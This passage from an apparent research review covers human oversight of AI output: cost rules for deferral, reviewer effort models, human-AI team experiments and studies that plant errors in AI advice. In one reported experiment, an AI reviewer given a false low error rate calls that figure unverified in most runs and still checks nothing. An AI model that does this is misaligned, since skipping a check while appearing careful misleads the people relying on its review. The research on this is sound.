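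Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, tested deferral to an expert on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River in the north-western United States will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and an expert review at 1. A review is therefore worthwhile when a "cool" prediction has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, or a "warm" prediction more than a 33% chance. They compared several policies on 1,208 days, with a simulated expert who was always right.

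| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the model's predictions as they are | 0% | About 2.6 |
| Treat a day as warm unless the model is very sure it is cool | 0% | 0.60 |
| Chow's rule, using the model's stated confidence | 31% | 0.42 |
| A second model trained to predict the first one's errors | 44% | 0.57 |
| Review every day | 100% | 1.00 |

Chow's rule had the lowest cost, although the second model was slightly better at ranking days by risk of error. Making the AI more cautious about the costlier kind of mistake cut the cost from 2.6 to 0.60 without a reviewer, which accounted for most of the saving.

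Those figures depend on a perfect expert. Yu and colleagues prove that deferral improves accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the AI on the cases the AI passes on. The second model's policy also sends days to review when an error is unlikely but would be expensive, so the AI was right on 93% of the days reviewed. A simulated reviewer who was right 90% of the time therefore lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while one who was right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. A reviewer who lowers accuracy can still save money by preventing expensive errors.

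Experiments with people also support dividing work between people and AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found in an online fact-checking experiment that the best policy automates cases where the AI is confident and gives people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the prediction added negligible benefit beyond dividing the cases. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) also found that dividing fact-checks by confidence was more accurate than using human or AI ratings alone.

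### When the AI's confidence is a poor guide

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI's confidence picks out its errors, using 16 systems and 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence percentage. The researchers used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold for each system, below which a case would go to a clinician. They used the other half to test whether the combined process met a reliability target.

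Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence on long-running agents, cites this result to show that researchers can measure the cost of oversight.

The combined reliability is

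share accepted × accuracy on accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewer's accuracy.

Chatrath and colleagues had no clinicians review cases and instead assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time. Under that assumption, their results imply that GPT-5.4 was right on about 78% of the cases it did not defer, and Sonnet 5 on about 84%. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence did this (correlation −0.12), so a company cannot choose a system for deferral by its accuracy score.

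The size of the gap in review rates is less certain than its cause. Some systems use only a few confidence values, so a small change in the threshold can send many more cases to review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but 61.9% of Qwen's cases needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's. This was because Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave far more reliability than the target required. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a person. Reviewers were assumed to be 90% reliable, and no division of the work could be more reliable than they were.

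### What the rule hides

**Delay.** A human check adds delay as well as wage costs. If each day's delay in paying a claim costs the insurer $10, a two-day queue costs $20, nearly all of the $20.50 that a check is worth at a 5% error rate. When a driverless car must decide whether to brake, a human has no time to review the decision.

**Rare catastrophic errors.** L is an average, so the rule can overvalue a reviewer who misses rare, expensive errors. Suppose that out of 1,000 errors, 999 cost $1 each and one costs $1 million, which makes L about $1,000. A reviewer who fixes all the small errors and misses the large one has a d of 99.9%. At a 5% error rate, the rule values this reviewer's catches at about $50 per claim, but they actually save about five cents. To avoid this, d must be the share of the total loss that the reviewer prevents. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial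 Document Recognition* also proposes separate limits for each critical type of error, such as wrong amounts or account numbers, so that good results elsewhere cannot hide them. If a single loss could bankrupt an insurer, the insurer has reason to pay for more checking than the rule recommends.

The rule leaves out accountability. A rejected claimant may want a named person to explain the decision and reconsider it, and an organisation can count this as a benefit of the check. But a reviewer who approves everything adds only a signature, and may be blamed for errors they had no real chance of catching.

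**Changing conditions.** The rule treats p as fixed, but an AI's error rate can rise sharply when its inputs change. Yu and colleagues' river model was wrong on about 7% of days at its own station. When they applied it without retraining to ten other river stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, yet Chow's rule sent only 8% to 36% of them to a reviewer because the model's confidence stayed high. A separate test compared each day's weather and river data with the training data and flagged every day at all ten stations. Sending all those days to a perfect simulated reviewer had the lowest cost of any policy at eight stations.

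The test could detect that the model was given unfamiliar data, but not which predictions were wrong. Temperatures at several stations never passed 18°C in the months studied, so the experiment was severe. An organisation that drops its human check because the measured error rate is low still needs to audit a random sample of cases, including those where the model is confident, to notice if the rate rises.

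### How much effort a reviewer makes

The cost rule also treats d as fixed, but d depends on how long the reviewer looks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models the choice of how long to check, using wartime research on how long to search for a hidden target. If a draft contains an error, a reviewer who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error. A found error takes R minutes to repair, and a missed one takes up L minutes later.

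An extra minute of checking is worth p·(L − R)/κ at the start, and its value shrinks as the reviewer goes on without finding anything. The reviewer should stop when the next minute is worth less than a minute. Checking therefore pays at all only if p is above

p† = κ/(L − R).

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and L is 600 minutes, so p† is about 0.85%. For error rates p above p†, the best checking time is κ·ln(p/p†). The table lists this time for several error rates.

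| AI error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 97% | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

As the AI improves, a sensible reviewer spends less time checking its work and catches a smaller share of its errors. The work is finished faster but is no more accurate until the AI is good enough to need no check. A low catch rate therefore does not necessarily mean that the reviewer is careless.

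Overestimating the AI's accuracy does more damage than underestimating it. A reviewer who believes the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft but lets through ten times as many errors, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who underestimates the AI by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. These figures assume one error per draft and a particular search pattern. Other patterns change the numbers, but a reviewer who trusts the AI too much still never checks longer or lets through fewer errors than one who judges its accuracy correctly.

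Lijo tested parts of the theoretical model with language models instead of people as reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs containing nine figures, some with one planted error, by looking up lines in company accounts. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. When Lijo gave it the true error rate, it usually checked nothing at 2% and always checked everything at 10% or more. The theoretical model had predicted that checking would increase gradually with the error rate, but 96% of reviews involved either no lookups or all nine.

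In another test, Lijo told an AI reviewer that 3% of drafts contained an error, when the true rate was 30%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. Adding an instruction to treat the 3% figure as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. The experiment shows that a misleading track record can stop an AI reviewer that follows stated costs from checking. It does not show how people would respond, though Agarwal and colleagues found that people made less effort when the AI was confident.

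Reviewers may also bear only part of the loss from the errors they miss. If the employer loses 600 minutes to a missed error but the reviewer loses only 60, p† for the reviewer rises from 0.85% to 10%. The reviewer would then rationally skip checks that the employer wants. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) show in *Delegation and Verification under AI* that, for this reason, even workers without automation bias can delegate too much and check too little. They also find that a tiny difference in two workers' ability to verify output may lead one to check carefully and the other to stop checking.

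### Checks that are much cheaper than the work

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. The Jacobian conjecture in algebra says that if a certain determinant built from a set of polynomials is a non-zero constant, other polynomials can undo what the set does. In 2026 a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable showed that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A person can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

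A long proof is hard to check by hand, but a computer can check it if someone writes it in a formal language. On October 18, 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules, was ready the next day. OpenAI released both versions that month, according to *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). Mathematicians still have to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the intended conjecture, but this is far less work than checking every step of the proof.

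In the cost rule, such a check has a d close to 1, an s close to 0 and a small c. It is worth its cost whenever p exceeds c/L, so a $1 check against a $1,000 loss is worthwhile at any error rate above 0.1%. The 1.6% floor in the insurance example no longer applies because the checker does not spoil right answers.

Most office work allows only partial checks of this kind. Software can confirm that an invoice's total equals its subtotal plus tax and fees, minus any discount. But the check also fails when the supplier added wrong, and it passes when the AI reads every amount correctly but assigns the invoice to the wrong company. A person still has to check what the arithmetic does not cover. Partial checks can still reduce errors by shortening the reviewer's search. In Lijo's model, halving the average time to find an error halves the share of drafts that go out with one, from 0.85% to 0.42%.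 In the same model, an AI that errs less often mostly saves the reviewer time.

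## Laboratory experiments that compare humans, AI and the two together

In laboratory experiments, people who work with an AI do better on average than people who work alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Researchers found this first with image classifiers and other prediction programs, and later with generative AI. Results vary widely between tasks, and some human-AI pairs do better than either the person or the AI alone.

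### Experiments from 2020 to 2023

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that gave scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the pair. These papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023, described 106 experiments and supplied 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. To pool tasks as different as classifying images and writing code, the researchers converted each comparison to Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation and corrected for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it.

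| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better member | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| – tasks that involve a decision | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| – tasks that involve creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| – person better than the AI alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| – AI better than the person alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

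About 85% of the effect sizes came from decision tasks, in which participants chose from a fixed set of options. Only 34 came from creation tasks, such as writing text. The gain on creation tasks was not statistically significant, although the difference between the two types of task was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks often combine a part that needs human insight with routine filling-in that an AI does well, so the work divides naturally. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final choice.

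Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered most. In the tasks by Cabrera and colleagues described earlier, the pair did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were weaker, but beat both the person and the AI at classifying birds, where people were stronger. The overall figure of −0.23 therefore depends on which tasks researchers chose. Its position between 0.46 and −0.54 implies that the AI was stronger in roughly seven out of ten comparisons. A collection with more tasks that people do well would have given a better average for pairs.

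The method is also slightly biased against pairs. The researchers compare the pair with the human or the AI, whichever scored higher, and when the two are about equally good, the higher score is partly luck. With 50 people in a group, this raises the score the pair has to beat by less than 0.1 in units of g, which could explain part of the −0.23 but not the −0.54. By contrast, the estimated gain over the human, 0.64, may be too high, because statistical tests suggested that journals had favoured studies in which AI helped people.

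Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference to how well the pair did. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, the reanalysis of these studies described earlier, linked explanations to synergy only where participants also got feedback. The pair beat its better member by 0.30 with both explanations and feedback, and fell short by 0.31 with explanations alone, but the 0.30 figure comes from 24 effect sizes and its interval includes zero.

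### Repeating the comparison with generative AI

Most of these experiments used AI that predates today's language models. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect among its studies from 2022 and 2023. This left open the possibility that newer AI worked better with people.

The generative AI studies collected since then do not support that hope. *AutoAnalysis*, by Vaccaro and colleagues, draws on almost none of the same experiments. It found that human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. The shortfall is based on 54 experiments, and dropping eight outliers reduces it to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

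Some details differed from the earlier meta-analysis. Experiments that gave the person and the AI different parts of the task showed more synergy than those that did not. Explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone, whereas the earlier meta-analysis found no effect. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that share one feature often share others, so these patterns are hypotheses for new experiments to test.

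AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for this review. A model from a different developer rechecked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and found no wrong numbers among the extracted results. The review includes only peer-reviewed papers, and because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably tested models much less capable than those available in late 2026. Synergy gets harder to achieve the more the AI outperforms the person.

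### Why radiologists gained nothing from a better AI

Averages across experiments do not explain why human-AI pairs underperform. To find out why, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients. For each X-ray, the researchers varied whether the radiologist saw an AI's probability that a condition was present, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI, a 2019 image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. The researchers took as the correct answer the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who judged the same cases with the clinical history.

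By that standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical combination of a radiologist's unaided judgment and the AI's prediction would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so each contained information that the other lacked. Yet showing radiologists the AI's prediction did not improve their accuracy on average, and it made them about 4% slower. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

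The radiologists moved their stated probabilities towards the AI's predictions, closing about 18% of the gap. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out. More evidence cannot make someone who weighs it correctly less accurate on average, so the radiologists must have been combining the information badly.

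Agarwal and colleagues estimated how they combined it. Probabilities are easiest to combine as log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The model that fitted best was

log-odds of final judgment = 0.26 × (evidence from the AI) + 0.88 × (log-odds of own judgment).

If the AI's evidence were independent of the radiologist's, each should get a weight of 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of that weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

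Suppose a radiologist sees clear lungs and puts the chance of a condition at 10%. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would triple the odds of the condition. But the prediction is based on a shadow that the radiologist has already examined and dismissed, so it adds no information and the radiologist should stay at 10%. With the weights above, they move to about 16%. In other cases the AI has detected something the radiologist missed, and then a weight of 0.26 is far too low.

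The researchers then calculated who should read which cases, assuming that a radiologist's time costs $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a cloudy patch in the lungs, the AI should decide nearly every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is very expensive, a radiologist should take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those should work without seeing the AI's prediction. These results assume that radiologists keep using predictions as they did in the experiment. If they weighed the evidence correctly, they should see the AI's prediction in many more cases.

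The study used other radiologists' opinions as the correct answers, which could favour people who think like those radiologists. The results held under several other ways of defining the correct answers, including one that dropped cases where the specialists were unsure.

### Dividing the cases or helping with all of them

The fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues tested such divisions of work directly. In July 2024, 1,501 people recruited online each judged whether 30 statements written from Wikipedia articles were true or false. Each person saw a probability from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no internet access in the experiment. People could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer and could win a further $20, with better odds for more accurate judgments.

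People were most useful when the AI was unsure. When it gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, they were right 62% of the time. When its probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by copying it. The researchers used these results to design several ways for people and the AI to work together, and tested five of them on new participants in September.

| Arrangement | Share of statements judged correctly |
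|---|---|
| People decide without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide every case and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide every case and see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides every case | 73.3% |
| The AI decides cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI decides cases where it is confident, and people decide the rest and see its probability | 74.9% |

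With the same AI and people recruited in the same way, the human-AI pair scored one point below the AI alone or 1.6 points above it, depending on who decided which cases. Most laboratory studies test only an arrangement like the second or third row, where a person decides every case with advice, so their results provide little evidence of what a better division of the work could achieve. In the fact-checking experiment, even an ideal statistical combination of each person's judgment with the AI's would have reached only 75.3%, so almost no improvement was possible over the best arrangement.

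People underused the AI here too, but unlike the radiologists, they did so because they were overconfident. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight people gave to the AI would add only 0.1. They suggest that professionals may know their own ability but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice, though nobody has tested this. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI gave it a 50% chance of being true, but this did little harm to accuracy.

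Agarwal and colleagues also predicted results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, with web access. Sol alone matched the official labels on 86.4% of statements. If people checked every statement after seeing Sol's probability, accuracy would fall by more than three points, to about 83.0%. The best division of work between Sol and people would send people 13.9% of statements and raise accuracy by less than half a point over Sol alone. For every 1,000 statements, people would review 139. At 47 seconds each, the first stage's average, this would take nearly two hours and yield about four more right answers, or roughly 27 minutes for each additional right answer.

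The researchers did not run this experiment. The forecast assumes that people would respond to a probability from Sol as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. The forecast may also understate Sol's accuracy, because 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers examined were on statements with a wrong or ambiguous label.

### Doctors with GPT-4

In a randomised trial published in 2024, Goh and colleagues asked physicians to diagnose patients from written descriptions. Some physicians could use GPT-4, while others had only conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the physicians' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model alone outscored the physicians who used it.

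*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reviews later studies, whose results are somewhat more favourable. Another randomised trial found a modest improvement on patient-care tasks when physicians received case information in stages. More recent work suggests that the gain depends more on training physicians to use AI, or on a set procedure for working with it, than on access to a model. If training helps, physicians in the first trial may have underperformed partly because they asked GPT-4 poor questions, and not only because they rejected its good answers.

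Cusacovich and colleagues ran a trial with 13 Spanish family doctors and 260 simulated consultations. The doctors could question a virtual patient, played by a language model, and request simple examinations. In about half of the consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. The doctors then submitted up to three diagnoses. The right one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. It came first in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took 10.7% longer.

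This is a gain over the human alone, but it does not show whether there was synergy. The trial also favored the assistant, because the doctors without it could not consult any reference source. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, and at least one of them is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors in the trial who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first in 55.8% of cases. In the other consultations, where the assistant ran in the background, doctors reached its wrong diagnosis on their own in 38.8% of cases. Without this comparison, the trial would have overstated overreliance by attributing all 55.8% to the AI. At most 17 points came from seeing the suggestion, and in a trial this small even that difference could be due to chance. The doctors and the AI also often made the same mistakes, which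 limits how many of the AI's errors the doctors could catch. Trials with planted errors more cleanly separate the effect of seeing a wrong suggestion from the mistakes doctors would make anyway.

### An inventory game in which people added something

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in which people improved on a language model. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants managed the stock of a single product. In each period, they chose how many units to order, earned a margin on each unit sold and paid to store unsold units. Demand could change suddenly, and an order could arrive late or never. Each participant played three games based on real demand data, one under each of the three arrangements that involve a person.

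| Arrangement | Score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| A standard ordering formula decides | 0.376 |
| A person decides and sees the formula's recommendation | 0.466 |
| A language model decides and sees the formula's recommendation | 0.482 |
| The model decides, and a person can give it guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person decides and sees the model's recommendation and reasoning | 0.534 |

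People who saw the model's advice scored about 11% higher than the model and 15% higher than people who had only the formula. Nobody played without a tool, so the experiment does not compare the pair with a person working alone. For a company that already uses such a formula, people with the formula are the more useful comparison.

Participants improved on the model only when they made each decision themselves. They did so by stepping in when it misinterpreted the situation, for example when it failed to detect that an order had been lost. Giving the model guidance every four periods did not raise its score, which is a poor sign for arrangements where a manager sets the direction and an AI agent does the work.

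Baek and colleagues showed that in the three games, at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the game, did better with the model's advice than either they or the model would have done alone. An average gain doesn't establish this, because it could also arise if weak players copied the model and strong players ignored it. Their theorem doesn't require testing the same person with and without advice. Suppose the model alone scores 50, and 70% of people who see its advice score above 55, compared with 30% of people who don't. Even if the same 30% would have passed 55 either way, at least 40% of people must have passed it because of the advice. Since 55 is above the model's own score, these people did better than both the model and themselves without advice.

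Several features of the game may explain why it succeeded where others failed. The model was only slightly better than people with the formula, so neither side dominated. Baek and colleagues point to the chain of linked decisions, the delayed feedback and the amount of context players can interpret. Orders are also numbers, so players could move part of the way towards the model's suggestion instead of accepting or rejecting it outright. Nobody has varied these features one at a time to see which matter. The paper's tests of models playing alone used small, fast models such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might leave players less to add.

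### What laboratory comparisons cannot show

Participants in laboratory experiments face few consequences for their errors. A radiologist may look more carefully when a real patient is waiting, or may have less time to look. Some evidence suggests that the radiology experiment was realistic. Its participants were about as accurate as the hospital radiologists who first read the scans, and a randomly assigned bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Most experiments also count every mistake equally, so they cannot show whether people prevent rare but very serious errors, which might justify keeping human workers.

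**Experience.** The typical experiment in the 2024 meta-analysis was a single session of 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. Someone who has used a tool for a year may have learned where it fails, or may have stopped checking it. A short period of feedback is not always enough to teach people to use AI well. The fact-checkers saw the right answer after every statement, but they still underused the AI, and their accuracy changed little as they went on.

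**Accountability.** Participants in these experiments do not have to defend their decisions to a patient, a manager or a court. A doctor who fears a lawsuit might follow the AI for protection, or might refuse to rule out a disease the AI has flagged. Laboratory results cannot show which of these is more common, or how often a company's rules push staff to agree with its software.

The 2024 meta-analysis could include only experiments that scored the person, the AI and the pair, so it excluded tasks that neither can do alone. Even when the AI is scored alone, its results may depend on a person's work. In the simulated consultations, the assistant knew only what the doctor's questions had revealed, so its diagnoses depended on the doctor's skill. Written cases don't show this dependence because somebody has already examined the patient and chosen which findings to include. An AI that scores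 well on written cases still needs a person or another system to gather that information before it can replace a doctor.

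## Experiments that plant errors in the AI's advice

When researchers plant errors in an AI's advice, people, including experienced doctors and doctors trained to judge AI output critically, accept many of them. Researchers have tested ways to help people catch more errors, and several work, but some of these also lead people to reject more correct answers.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating on which 1 and 2 mean benign and 4 and 5 suggest cancer. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

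| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestion was right but a large difference when it was wrong. Even the very experienced readers gave the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong suggestion.

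These rates imply that an inexperienced reader corrected about two of the 12 wrong suggestions and changed nearly six of the 28 right ones to a wrong category. Such a reader would have categorized about 62% of the 40 mammograms correctly, compared with 70% for copying every suggestion. A very experienced reader made about as many corrections as new errors and got about 71% right.

Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, so the fall from 79.7% to 19.8% does not show how much harm the wrong advice did. A reader who would score 50% alone might gain 30 points from correct suggestions and lose 30 to wrong ones, which would produce about the same gap.

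In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, weak bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63% unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60% to 47%, and very experienced readers stayed at 63%. These percentages come from only 30 readings each, but they suggest that false alarms mostly mislead people who are less sure of their own judgment.

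### Doctors using ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could consult ordinary reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients. Three physicians who did not know which group each doctor was in graded the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

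Doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those with flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones.

The researchers planted errors in only three of the six cases. If the whole loss came from those three, the doctors' scores on them dropped by about 28 points. Some of the loss may have come from the other three, because a doctor who noticed an error might also have trusted the correct recommendations less. Only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT at all, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did was probably larger than the average.

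The trial had no group of untrained doctors, so it does not show whether the course helped. It also had no group without ChatGPT. It compares doctors who got only correct advice with doctors whose advice was wrong half the time, and neither matches the accuracy of a tool a hospital would buy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes for such reasons that studies like these don't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below an unaided baseline.

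### Natural errors and the form of the answer

Some researchers use a model's own mistakes instead of planting errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to type diagnoses for 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group worked without a model, and three other groups saw GPT-4 output in different formats.

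| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4 right | Gain over the control group | How often they adopted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (could be chance) | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (could be chance) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

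The ranges separate cases in which GPT-4's explanation was right from cases in which it was wrong.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice errors, but their figures only partly support this. Doctors who saw the reasoning adopted wrong diagnoses less often than those who saw a list of five diagnoses, but about as often as those who saw the plain answer. Part of the gain from reasoning came from GPT-4 getting one more case right when it reasoned step by step. The reasoning had no significant effect in the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, though an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured it. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists.

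The list did worst, even though it contained the right diagnosis in three of the seven cases where its first entry was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, also used natural errors. At a hospital in Chengdu, China, 28 doctors each diagnosed five patients with rare blood diseases from real admission records. They answered first on their own, again after seeing ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model, and a third time after seeing the model's reasoning. Doctors who were not blood specialists improved so much with the list that their scores no longer differed significantly from the specialists'. The specialists did not improve significantly.

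The benefit largely disappeared when the model's list omitted the right diagnosis, which the researchers call a biased response. The odds that a doctor failed to improve were then about 46 times as high, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The confidence interval runs from 6 to 5,868, so the direction of the effect is clear but its size is very uncertain. The result is also partly inevitable, because a list without the right answer is unlikely to lead a doctor to it. The researchers counted unchanged answers together with answers that got worse, so the figure does not show how many doctors abandoned a right diagnosis because of the model.

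Spitzer and colleagues found a benefit from reasoning, while the blood disease study found none. But the doctors in Chengdu saw the reasoning only after they had used the list, which may have left little room for improvement.

### Why people miss errors

Accepting an answer takes less work than checking it, and an eye-tracking study of mammography suggests that people look less carefully when an AI gives the all-clear. The typical reader found 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI had wrongly marked the case as clear, according to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. In those cases, readers' eyes rested on the images less often and for less time. Readers in Dratsch's study also got faster as their session went on, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release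 from RSNA, the society that published the study. That could reflect less checking or more practice.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports earlier findings that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Some reviewers cannot check the answer at all because they lack the knowledge. A doctor who has never seen a rare disease will not recognise that the AI has missed it, however carefully they read. Differences in knowledge would explain why experience protected readers in the mammography and aneurysm studies. Sánchez cites evidence that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as biased thinking does, and that training aimed only at bias has had inconsistent results.

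**Fluent wording.** Language models' wrong answers read as smoothly as their right ones. This plausibly makes errors harder to notice, but Sánchez found no study that tested it directly. The explanation experiment provides some indirect evidence. Whether GPT-4's explanation was right made little difference to how often doctors followed its diagnosis, so they may not have been using the explanation to judge the answer. People may also take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent.

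Errors can also be too rare to keep a reviewer alert, as Bainbridge warned. The planted-error experiments cannot test this, because their errors are frequent. People in these experiments miss errors even when a third or half of the advice is wrong. Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may have taught the radiologists to trust the system, as a good track record would at work.

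### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that force people to think about an AI's answer before they accept it. They analysed the answers of 199 online participants, who saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI named the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. In the rest, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing a less important one.

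Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table gives the share of photographs in which participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

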